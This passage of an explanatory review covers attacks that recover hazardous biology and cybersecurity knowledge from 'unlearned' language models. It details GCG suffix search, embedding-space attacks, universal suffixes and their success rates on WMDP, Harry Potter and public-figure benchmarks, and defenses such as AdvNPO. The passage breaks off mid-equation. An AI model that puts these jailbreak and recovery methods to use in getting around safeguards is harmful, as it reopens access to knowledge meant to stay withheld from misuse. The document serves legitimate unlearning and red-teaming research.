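# Recovering unlearned hazardous knowledge from language models with optimized prompts

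## What unlearning claims to do and how recovery is measured

A large language model learns from text that its developers gather mostly from the internet. Nobody can read all of it beforehand, and some of it contains information that could help a person do great harm, such as making a virus more dangerous or breaking into a computer system. The trained model can then answer questions about these subjects. In machine unlearning, developers edit the trained model to try to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. The original model is the model before this edit, and the unlearned model is the model after it.

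Researchers have tested such edits with attacks that use optimization to search for text or input vectors that make the unlearned model answer correctly again. The experiments from 2024 to 2026 examine how much of the lost ability comes back and what this recovery shows about the edit.

Unlearning began as a response to privacy law, according to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). A company that has to delete a person's record may also have to remove its influence from any model trained on it. The strictest standard from that setting is that the edited model should be indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the deleted data. Retraining a model with billions of parameters is too expensive, so developers edit the existing model instead. Hazardous knowledge is harder to target than the particular records named in a privacy request, because it spans a whole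 field of which the developer has only samples.

### Why refusal is not enough

The usual safeguard against misuse is refusal training. Developers train the model on many harmful requests paired with polite refusals, and it learns to decline. The hazardous information can remain in the model, so a jailbreak, which is a prompt that bypasses the refusals, gives the user access to everything the model has learned.

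In 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) showed that a computer could produce such prompts without human ingenuity. The group used an automatic search to find strings of text that made a model comply when placed after a harmful request. With these strings, the open model Vicuna complied with 99 of 100 harmful requests. Strings optimized on open models also worked on commercial systems whose weights the group had never seen, in up to 84% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. These figures are for 2023 models, and models with later refusal training may resist the same strings better. Still, whenever refusal is the only barrier, a single way around it is enough to make the model comply.

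Developers could instead filter the dangerous text out before training. Li and colleagues point out that an adversary may put the information back by finetuning (training the model further on a small dataset), and that most users cannot choose what a model is trained on. They propose unlearning as the last step before a company deploys its model. If the knowledge has been removed, a jailbreak cannot extract it. Their proposal is meant for companies that keep their weights private and give customers access only through an interface, and they do not promise the same protection for models whose weights anyone can download.

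Unlearning also removes useful knowledge, since much of what helps an attacker in computer security also helps a defender. One proposal is for companies to serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, matches kinds of unwanted content to the depth of forgetting each requires. It requires only that a model stop reproducing copyrighted text under ordinary use, but it requires real forgetting of hazardous knowledge, because a determined adversary will try every available way to recover it.

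### The WMDP questions and their scoring

To measure unlearning and recovery, researchers need a test of hazardous knowledge that they can publish without spreading the hazard. Most of the experiments use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls a specialized standard for this purpose. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

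The questions measure hazardous knowledge only by proxy. They cover material that is adjacent to the dangerous knowledge, leads up to it or forms part of it, and the compilers removed any question their experts flagged as sensitive. Such a proxy may not track the dangerous knowledge itself. To check, Li and colleagues kept 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test of one model before and after unlearning. Both times, the model scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. A high score still does not show that a model is dangerous, since the model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan.

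Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets 25% right. The researcher gives the model the question and options, then reads the probability it assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. The most probable letter counts as the answer, so even a model that would have replied with a refusal or gibberish gets a score. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses this scoring because it can detect knowledge in a model that declines to answer.

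A model could also score 25% because the edit ruined it, so researchers also test it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability covering 57 subjects. A good edit lowers the WMDP score to about 25% and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. Some early methods did neither. LLMU, for example, lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 58.1% to 44.7%, but its WMDP biology score only from 63.7% to 59.5%. RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, brought the same model down to 31.2% on biology and 28.2% on cybersecurity while lowering its MMLU score by one point.

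That overall average doesn't show some of the damage to subjects close to the target. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions and from 65% to 45% on its computer security questions, although both subjects contain plenty of harmless introductory material. The group did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they doubted the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

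### What the training objectives ask for

An unlearning method starts with a forget set, which is text containing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which is text containing knowledge to keep. WMDP's forget set for biology consists of the research papers its questions came from, and its forget set for cybersecurity consists of passages from GitHub. Training excludes the questions themselves because the method should remove knowledge of the whole subject, not just the answers to those questions.

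Refusal training makes a useful comparison, and one of the unlearning methods derives from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without the reinforcement learning that earlier preference training needed. In the notation of Łucki and colleagues, DPO minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

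Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model being trained, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen copy of the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ controls how far the new model may move from the original, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the original model, and lowers that of the rejected one. Training a model to refuse hazardous questions uses refusals as the preferred answers and correct answers as the rejected ones.

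NPO, or negative preference optimization, drops half of this. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats every item in the forget set as a rejected answer with no preferred partner, and deletes the term for $y_w$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

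The symbols mean the same as before, but $y$ is now the answer that the model should unlearn. The formula doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

The second form, which *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) gives alongside the first, shows more clearly why NPO replaced a cruder method called gradient ascent. Ordinary training makes the text in the dataset more probable. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set and keeps pushing the probability down until training stops or the model no longer works. If $r$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, then NPO pushes down the log-probability of an answer with a strength equal to the derivative of the loss, $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r$ equals 1 and the push equals 1, exactly as in gradient ascent. Once the answer has become a hundred times less probable, the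 push is down to about 0.02 (taking $\beta = 1$ for simplicity), so NPO has little further effect on answers it has already made improbable.

Plain NPO was still too harsh for a field as broad as biology, and when Łucki and colleagues applied it to the WMDP material, their models soon lost their general ability. They added a retain term, $-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, which rewards the model for keeping the correct answers in the retain set probable. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of this reward. Their NPO results are for this version.

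RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the inside of the model and pays no attention to its answers. A language model processes text in layers. For every token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, each layer computes a long list of numbers, the activations, and hands it to the next layer. RMU minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert_2^2\right].$$

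$M_\theta(t)$ is the activation vector for token $t$ at one chosen layer of the model in training, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same vector in the original model, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$. The unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ points in a fixed, randomly chosen direction, and the number $c$ scales it. The double bars measure the distance between two vectors. The left-hand term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a single large, meaningless vector that is of little use to the later layers. The right-hand term keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of the original model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

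In an earlier version of the method, Li and colleagues steered the activations towards those of a novice in the subject. They later found that the gain came from the size of the activations, so a random direction worked equally well. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, and they concede that it may therefore obscure the knowledge more than it removes it.

None of the three unlearning objectives measures what the weights still encode. The DPO and NPO losses are computed from the probabilities of answers, and the RMU loss from activations in one layer. Training can therefore lower the loss either by removing the knowledge or by preventing the model from using it in its answers, and the objectives don't favor one over the other.

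The scores cannot separate them either. Łucki and colleagues compared all three methods on Zephyr-7B, with the following accuracies in percent:

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 57.1 |
| NPO with retain term | 29.5 | 52.1 |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9 | 49.7 |

The model that had only learned to refuse got the lowest biology score. Taking the most probable letter as the model's answer was supposed to measure knowledge despite refusals, but it didn't here, probably because of the training examples. They had the same multiple-choice layout as the test, and each rejected answer began with the letter of the correct option, so DPO acted directly on the letters that the test compares. A score near 25% is therefore equally consistent with a model that has forgotten the subject and one that has learned to withhold what it knows. Researchers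 have to attack the model to determine which is true.

### How the search for a prompt works

The best-known attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that Zou and colleagues devised in 2023. It starts with a string of arbitrary tokens next to the question and changes the string step by step to lower the loss $\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y^\star \mid x)$, where $x$ is the whole input, including the string, and $y^\star$ is the text that the attacker wants at the start of the reply. A lower loss means the reply is more likely to start with $y^\star$. Against refusal training, Zou and colleagues set $y^\star$ to an agreeable opening that repeats the request, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

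This search is difficult because an attacker can't change a token slightly, as they could a pixel in an image, and has to swap it for another token. Testing every possible swap is impractical. With ten positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, finding a single improvement this way would take 300,000 runs of the model. GCG avoids testing every swap by using the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each input.

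In each step, the attacker computes the gradient once and uses it to rank the possible replacements at every position of the string. The ranking is a rough estimate because swapping a token is not a tiny change. The attacker therefore draws a random sample from the best-ranked candidates and runs the model on each to find its true loss, then keeps the string with the lowest loss and starts the next step from it. An older method, AutoPrompt, chooses one position in advance and considers replacements only there. This small difference had a large effect. GCG got Vicuna to produce the exact target text in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. The attacker can also add up the losses for many questions and look for one string that works for all of them, which researchers call a universal string.

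GCG computes gradients, which requires the model's weights. An adversary who can only send queries can therefore use GCG only by submitting a string that someone has already optimized on another model. Shankar and colleagues list GCG among the attacks open to such an adversary, which is true only in this sense.

GCG changes only the model's input, so researchers call it an input-space attack. Embedding-space attacks are also in this category. In these, the attacker optimizes the vectors that the model receives in place of tokens. The vectors need not correspond to real words, which gives the search far more freedom. An attack that alters the model's weights or activations is a tampering attack.

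Target text is harder to choose for an unlearned model, because the agreeable opening that gets a model past a refusal contains no biology. In the first trial on WMDP, GCG with such a target failed against RMU. Later attackers kept GCG's optimization step but changed the loss.

### Suppression, removal and the recovery fraction

An unlearning edit may suppress knowledge or remove it. Suppression leaves the knowledge encoded in the weights but keeps it out of the output under ordinary prompts, while removal means the weights no longer encode it, so anyone who wants it back has to supply it again. Shankar and colleagues add a middle level, "representation-level attenuation", between a mere change of behavior and true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. By that definition, none of the gradient-based methods in their survey, which runs to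 mid-2026, achieves true forgetting. Experiments that compare an attacked model with one that never saw the material are rarer, and they come last among the cases.

Most attack studies rely on a criterion that does not require retraining. Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if any method recovers significant accuracy either without changing the weights or by training on data that has little or no mutual information with the target knowledge. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. General Wikipedia articles contain almost no information about the questions in WMDP, so a model that answers those questions again after training on such articles can hardly have learned the answers from them.

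If an attack adds no hazardous knowledge to the model but the model then produces it, the knowledge was already there. The criterion therefore excludes the most obvious attack, which is to retrain the unlearned model on the forget set. Any model capable of learning would end up with the knowledge that way, whether or not unlearning had removed it, although the group does regard unusually fast relearning as a sign that some of it had remained.

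The criterion is demanding, since one successful attack outweighs any number of failed ones, but it gives no figure for "significant". On 1,273 questions, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so chance could explain a rise of one or two points from 25% but not a rise of ten. Whether ten points are enough to call the edit a failure is a matter of judgment.

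To compare attacks on different models one needs a common scale. The recovery fraction is the share of the lost accuracy that an attack restores:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{attacked}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on the same questions. Suppose that a model scores 70% before unlearning and 30% after it, and that an attack brings it to 50%. Unlearning took away 40 points, the attack gave back 20, and the recovery fraction is 20/40, or one half. An attack without effect scores 0, and one that restores the original accuracy scores 1. Values slightly above 1 can occur, because the attacked model may happen to do better than the original.

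Lucky guesses cancel out of the fraction. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is $0.25 + 0.75k$. When this expression replaces each of the three accuracies in the formula, the 0.25 disappears from every difference and the 0.75 cancels, leaving the share of the lost knowledge that came back. Real models also have partial knowledge that lets them rule out one or two options, so the fraction only approximates this share.

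The recovery fraction is less reliable where unlearning removed little. Li and colleagues found that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by 32.5 points on the biology questions but by only 15.8 on the cybersecurity questions, where the original model was already weak. A one-point change in the score after an attack therefore moves the recovery fraction by 0.03 in biology and 0.06 in cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues put their biology results first for this reason.

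Researchers draw two inferences from recovery measurements, and the cases below test both. When an attack recovers the answers, they infer that the weights held the knowledge all along and that unlearning only suppressed it. This assumes that the optimized input, or a little training on other material, supplied none of the answers itself. When a strong search fails to recover the answers, they infer that the knowledge has been removed, which assumes that the search would have found the answers if they were still there.

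## Early recoveries on harmless subjects: Harry Potter and public figures

Some of the first recoveries involved harmless subjects. Researchers can publish the questions and the model's replies on such subjects, so readers can judge whether an answer was recovered. The questions in the two experiments below were also open-ended, so the model had to write the answer instead of choosing from four options, and guessing would rarely have worked.

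### A model made to forget Harry Potter

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, one of Meta's open models, to forget Harry Potter, and released the result. Early the next year, it was still the only publicly available unlearned language model. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used it to test whether an optimized input could make the model answer questions about Harry Potter again.

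GPT-4 wrote 55 questions about the Harry Potter books, each with a short answer, and the researchers checked the set by hand. A reply counted as correct if it contained the right keyword. The original Llama-2 model answered 19 questions correctly (34.5%), and the unlearned model answered 2 (3.6%). Because the gap is only 17 questions, a single question changes the recovery fraction by about 0.06.

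The unlearned model made up most of its wrong answers. When the group asked for Harry's two best friends, the model named Sarah and Tom. When they asked for his godfather, it mentioned a novel by Robert Galbraith. Galbraith is J.K. Rowling's pen name, so unlearning may have left some link between the question and Rowling.

### Optimizing vectors instead of words

A language model starts by replacing every token with a vector from a fixed table, and all its later computation uses these vectors. GCG can only choose entries from the table. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker adds one or more free vectors after the question and adjusts the numbers in them directly. Each step follows the rule

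$$e^{(t+1)} = e^{(t)} - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_e\,\mathcal{L}\left(x \,\Vert\, e^{(t)},\, y^\star\right)\right),$$

where $e^{(t)}$ stands for the free vectors after $t$ steps, $x$ for the vectors of the question, and $\Vert$ for placing one after the other. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ and the target text $y^\star$ have the same meaning as in GCG. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so every number moves by the same small amount $\eta$.

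Optimizing embedding vectors directly is much easier than searching over tokens, where the gradient only roughly ranks the possible swaps. The attacker can move the vectors in small steps, which keeps the gradient accurate, and can change all positions at once. Schwinn and colleagues also set no limit on how far the vectors could move from those of real tokens. On harmful requests that models normally refuse, GCG took more than 1,300 seconds on average, while the embedding-space attack took less than 1.5. The embedding-space attack also succeeded on every request for all five models in that comparison, including two that their developers had trained to withstand adversarial attacks.

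But the attacker must feed vectors directly into the model, which requires the weights. When the group replaced each optimized vector with the vector of the nearest real token, the attack stopped working. A customer who can only type text into a company's interface therefore can't use it directly.

For each question, the group used an agreeable opening as the target text, such as a sentence that begins with "Certainly" and stops just before the friends' names. No target contained the answer, which was a useful precaution because *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) later showed that a single optimized vector can make a model output 150 random characters.

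### One vector for all questions, and a look at the middle layers

The group ran the attack in two forms. An individual attack optimizes separate vectors for each question. A universal attack looks for one set of vectors that works for all $N$ questions, by lowering the average loss:

$$\min_e\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\left(x_i \,\Vert\, e,\, y_i^\star\right).$$

They also varied where they read the answer. Normally only the activations of the last layer become text. It is possible to apply the same final conversion to an earlier layer and see which token it would have produced. In their multi-layer attack, the group did this for all 32 layers at every step of the reply, and continued the text with the last layer's token. If the edit blocked an answer only late in the model, the answer might still show up in the middle. These are the percentages of questions for which a correct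 answer appeared:

| Attack | Layers read | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | last only | 20.0 | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| Individual | all | 25.5 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| Universal | last only | 25.5 | 25.5 | 16.4 |
| Universal | all | 30.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 |

Surprisingly, vectors made for a single question worked less well on that question than vectors shared across questions, and using more vectors worked less well than using fewer. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The loss depends only on the opening words of the answer, so a search with enough freedom can make the model produce those words without improving the rest of the answer. A single vector shared across 55 questions gives the search less freedom to do this.

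Reading all the layers raised the best score from 25.5% to 30.9%, a gain of three questions. The first 16 layers contributed no correct answers, and the last layer contributed the most. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the edit left many answers in the middle layers that don't reach the model's final output. Some of the gain may come from having more outputs in which a keyword can appear.

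To test whether a universal vector also works on new questions, the group optimized one on a quarter of the set and tested it on the rest. It succeeded on 28.6% of the held-out questions (about 12 of 42), compared with 30.9% when they optimized and tested on the same questions. The small gap suggests that the vector had not merely adapted to particular questions. However, 28.6% is the best of several results. When the group used half of the questions for optimization and half for testing, the best score was 17.9% (about 5 of 28). With so few questions, the difference between the two splits could easily be chance. Even the lower score is well above the 3.6% that the unlearned model reached without an attack.

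### Many attempts against one

All the attack scores above are cumulative, meaning that a question counts as solved if the correct answer appears in at least one of many replies. The group collected these replies while the optimization was running, so each came from a slightly different vector. The main text of the final version gives the number of replies per question as 20, while its appendix gives it as 100.

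The original model's 34.5%, in contrast, comes from a single reply to each question. If we ignore this difference, the recovery fraction for the best attack is $(30.9-3.6)/(34.5-3.6)$, or 0.88. The group then combined the attack with repeated random sampling of replies and reached 38.2%. That would be a fraction of 1.12, which, taken literally, would mean the attack recovered more than the edit removed.

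Much of this comes from repeated attempts. When the group sampled 100 replies per question from the unlearned model without any attack, at least one was correct for 27.8% of the questions at the most favorable of five randomness settings. The other four settings gave between 7.3% and 23.6%. The average single sample was right 3.6% of the time. For the embedding-space attack, the average was 9.7% among replies in which the attack had produced the agreeable opening. Comparing single attempts in this way lowers the recovery fraction to $(9.7-3.6)/(34.5-3.6)$, or about 0.2.

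If every question had the same 3.6% chance of being answered correctly on each try, 100 tries would solve about 97% of them. They solved only 27.8%, so the successes must have come from a minority of questions that the unlearned model could still answer occasionally. For most of the others, 100 samples produced no correct answer.

A fair comparison would give the original model the same number of attempts, but the group does not report such a test. The unlearned model solved 27.8% of the questions in 100 samples, and the attacked model's combined score was 38.2%. If the original model solved 60% under the same conditions, a figure chosen only for illustration, the recovery fraction would be about 0.3. With any original score above 38.2%, the attacked model would no longer appear to do better than the original.

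Researchers should also run the same attack on the original model, because an optimized input can draw more out of a model even where unlearning has suppressed nothing. In a separate test, Schwinn and colleagues took an unedited Llama-3-8B model and optimized one universal vector on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book. On 100 unseen pairs, the vector doubled the word overlap between the model's continuation and the real next sentence, from 0.11 to 0.22.

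The cumulative score is still the right one for a developer who must keep something secret, because a single leak may be enough to reveal it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) examined the same Harry Potter model and found that its most probable reply suggested that no information remained, while random sampling still produced correct answers. *Leak@k* (2025) adds that even an average over many samples understates the risk, since a user can keep asking. According to the paper, a rare sample can reveal so much because once the first token of a sensitive answer has come up by chance, the model assigns a much higher probability to the tokens that complete it. But a user who doesn't already have the answer must still pick it out from many wrong ones.

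The group's second test is harder to interpret. They trained Llama-2 on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and then used two variants of gradient ascent to make it unlearn the material. They scored its replies by word overlap with the correct answer. The attack raised this score from 0.28 and 0.26 to between 0.49 and 0.54. However, a reply in the right style shares many words with the correct answer even when its facts are wrong, and the group doesn't report a score for the attack on a model that had never learned about these authors.

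### Suffixes against models made to forget a person

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, returned to real tokens, which an attacker can type. They used NPO to make ten versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each meant to forget a different famous person. The questions came from RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning real-world knowledge. RWKU supplies no forget set, so they used texts about each person generated by the original model.

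Their Dynamic Unlearning Attack uses the optimization step of GCG to find one suffix $q$ for many questions:

$$\min_q\ -\sum_i \log p\left(y_i \mid x_i \,\Vert\, q\right).$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer to question $x_i$. Schwinn and colleagues aimed for a neutral opening, whereas this loss rewards the forgotten answer itself. The attacker must therefore already have some answers, and success on those questions is weak evidence that the model retained them. Yuan and colleagues addressed this by testing three situations. In the easiest, they optimized the suffix on the test questions. In the second, they optimized it on other questions about the same person, written by GPT-4. In the third, they optimized it on questions about five other people, whom other models had been trained to forget.

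The abstract states that the attack recovered unlearned knowledge "in 55.2% of the questions", without access to the unlearned model's parameters. The introduction gives 54%. Both figures are averages of ROUGE-L recall, the measure shown in the graph of the results, rather than percentages of questions answered correctly. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear, in the same order, in the reply. If the answer is "Stephen King" and the model writes "Stephen Hawking", it gets half the credit.

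The figure also includes everything the models could answer before the attack. On the same scale, the original model scored 76.9 and the NPO models scored 40.3, a loss of 36.6 points from unlearning. The largest gain from a suffix was 15.25 points, in the easiest situation, so the recovery fraction was at most about 0.42.

The suffix produced smaller gains on new questions or a new person, but it still helped more than ordinary rewording. GPT-4 did the rewording by giving each question a pretext, such as that the user was writing a biography. In one published example, a single suffix made a model name both a Stephen King novella collection and the Maine town where his family settled when he was eleven. Without the suffix, the model got both answers wrong, and the pretexts did not help.

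Suffixes optimized on the original model worked almost as well on the unlearned model as suffixes optimized on the unlearned model itself, and slightly better for new questions about the same person. Yuan and colleagues regard this as the more serious danger, since an attacker can prepare a suffix without having the unlearned model. However, the attacker needs the original model's weights, and anyone who has those can ask the original model the question. The danger would be real if suffixes optimized on one public model worked on the unlearned version of a different, private model, but the experiment did not test this.

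The transfer is more useful as evidence about how NPO changed the model. A string that raised the probability of an answer in the original model also raised it after NPO, even for questions not used in the search. We would expect this if NPO had left much of the original route from question to answer in place and only made the last step less likely.

### Training the model against the attack

The second half of the same work tries to close the gap. The idea, adversarial training, is to attack the model during unlearning and to train it until the attack fails. Running a token search at every training step would take far too long. But any adversarial suffix must act by changing the activations inside the model, so Yuan and colleagues change these directly. They call the method latent adversarial unlearning, and it solves

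$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{forget}}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\kappa}\ \mathcal{L}_\theta(x,\delta,y)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,\delta,y)$ is the negative log-probability of the answer $y$ after someone has added the vector $\delta$ to the activations at one chosen layer. The inner minimum is the attack. It looks for the vector, no longer than $\kappa$, that makes the forgotten answer most probable. The outer maximum is the defense, which changes the weights $\theta$ so that the answer stays improbable even with that vector in place. The group combined this with gradient ascent and with NPO, and named the results AdvGA and AdvNPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then scored as follows without any attack. The right-hand column covers related knowledge that should survive. A model that has forgotten J.K. Rowling, for example, should still be able to name Harry Potter's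 friends.

| Model | Forgotten person | Related knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| AdvGA | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 63.3 |

AdvNPO removed far more of the target knowledge than NPO, and roughly twice as much of the related knowledge (24.3 points against 12.5). According to the abstract, the loss of related knowledge is less than 11.6%, but the group measures this loss relative to the model after ordinary unlearning, not the original model. Even on that basis, the table shows a 15.7% loss for AdvNPO. Scores for general reasoning and factual knowledge hardly changed in this model, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the factual score was 28.8 after AdvGA, compared with 48.7 after plain gradient ascent.

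Results were mixed on a second benchmark, MUSE, which tests how well a model can forget a collection of news articles. The model reproduced much less of the articles' wording after AdvGA (a score of 22.8) than after gradient ascent (73.5). AdvNPO did not improve on NPO, since both reduced this score to about 11. Both also removed most of the knowledge the model should have kept, lowering its score on that knowledge from 55.2 to 11.0 with NPO and 7.3 with AdvNPO. MUSE also measures whether an outsider can still tell that the articles were in the training data, and a perfect edit would score close to zero. NPO scored −25.4, while AdvNPO scored −95.5, close to the unedited model's −99.8.

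The defense worked against the group's own suffixes. The attack raised the NPO models' score by nearly twice as much as the AdvNPO models' score, and suffixes from the original model had little effect on the AdvNPO models. If AdvNPO's gain was about 8 points, its recovery fraction was roughly 0.13, compared with 0.42 for NPO. But the group tried only this kind of attack, and only with suffixes optimized on the test questions.

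It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from training against an attack. The model trained with AdvNPO had forgotten more to begin with, but it had also suffered more damage, and plain NPO might have become harder to attack too if the group had let it do as much damage. In a test on one model, even adding a small random vector, with no optimization, lowered the score on the forgotten person below that of NPO. Vectors worked best when added in the early layers, while adding them in deep layers gave results closer to ordinary NPO. Vectors added to the input embeddings had no useful effect. The group attributes this to the vectors changing the whole prompt, whereas a real attacker would only add a suffix.

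### How later work has treated such defenses

Published attacks since 2024 appear to have focused on related defenses, not AdvNPO itself. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025), a survey, groups the method with latent adversarial training, which also perturbs activations. Both prepare a model for an attacker who changes the input or the activations. An attacker who has the weights can retrain the model instead, and *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) lists more than a dozen studies that used a little fine-tuning to restore abilities that earlier training had suppressed.

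Some defenders have therefore kept the two-sided training but replaced the attacker. Shankar and colleagues describe a version in which the inner step changes the weights. According to the work they survey, ordinary NPO leaves a model at a point where a slight change to the weights can undo the unlearning. Training against the worst such change is supposed to move the model to a flatter region, where retraining has less effect, and it also seems to help against jailbreaks.

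How well other defenses work also depends on what the attacker has. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) unlearns the forget set one part at a time, while training the model to retain the parts it has not yet unlearned. This makes the earlier parts harder to recover by fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, but it protects less well against fine-tuning on running text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tests an attacker who has the original model and the forget set and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations. When the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, this attack restored accuracy almost to its original level. A method that also altered the less prominent components of the activations resisted the attack much better.

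Suffix search has become less effective against the newest unlearning methods, at least on harmless subjects. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) built a model whose developers can switch off the part that holds its knowledge of Harry Potter. The model resisted a test that compares the length of the book text it reproduces with the length of the shortest optimized prefix needed to produce it, so text that requires a long prefix counts for little. *BLADE* (2026) tested GCG suffixes on TOFU's invented authors and reports that its method had the lowest attack success rate of those compared on the smallest forget set, and a rate close to the lowest on larger ones. Its protection weakened when the attacker could fine-tune the model on the forget set.

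## The first WMDP test, in which suffix search failed

When Li and colleagues published WMDP in March 2024, they also tested whether GCG could make an unlearned model give hazardous answers. They used the open model Yi-34B. Unlearning had lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 30.9% on the biology questions and from 45.8% to 29.2% on the cybersecurity questions.

They took one question from each subject and removed the four options, because GCG needs a target of several tokens and a multiple-choice answer is a single letter. They also reworded both questions slightly so that the original model refused to answer. The target was an opening phrase that repeats the request, as in the earlier attacks on refusal training.

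GCG got past the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. On the unlearned model, it still failed after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one A100 GPU. The biology reply was garbled characters, and the cybersecurity reply was repetitive broken English.

The group describes the experiment as qualitative and gives no score. They print only the beginning of the original model's replies. The biology excerpt does little more than restate the question, and the cybersecurity excerpt ends before the answer. There are good reasons not to print more, but readers can't tell whether the original model answered correctly or only stopped refusing.

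It is also unclear which unlearning method this result is about. The conference abstract by Li and colleagues presents RMU, and later papers cite the test as evidence about RMU. But in one version of the full paper, the abstract refers to RMU while the description of the test refers to an earlier method, CUT (contrastive unlearn tuning). For a hazardous text $x$, CUT trains the activations at the chosen layer towards $M_{\text{ref}}(x) + c\,\mathbf{h}$, where $M_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's activations on that text. The vector $\mathbf{h}$ is the original model's activations when prompted as a novice minus its activations when prompted as an expert, so adding it steers the model towards the novice. RMU's target, $c\,\mathbf{u}$, is the same for every text, and this difference affects the first explanation of why the attack failed.

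### A search without a useful gradient

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that RMU deprives GCG of the information it needs. They assume that unlearning has worked so well that every token of a hazardous text has the activation vector $c\,\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ at the edited layer, where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a small error. GCG ranks its possible token swaps by the gradient of the loss. If $h$ stands for the activations at the edited layer, the chain rule splits this gradient into two factors:

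$$\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_h \mathcal{L}.$$

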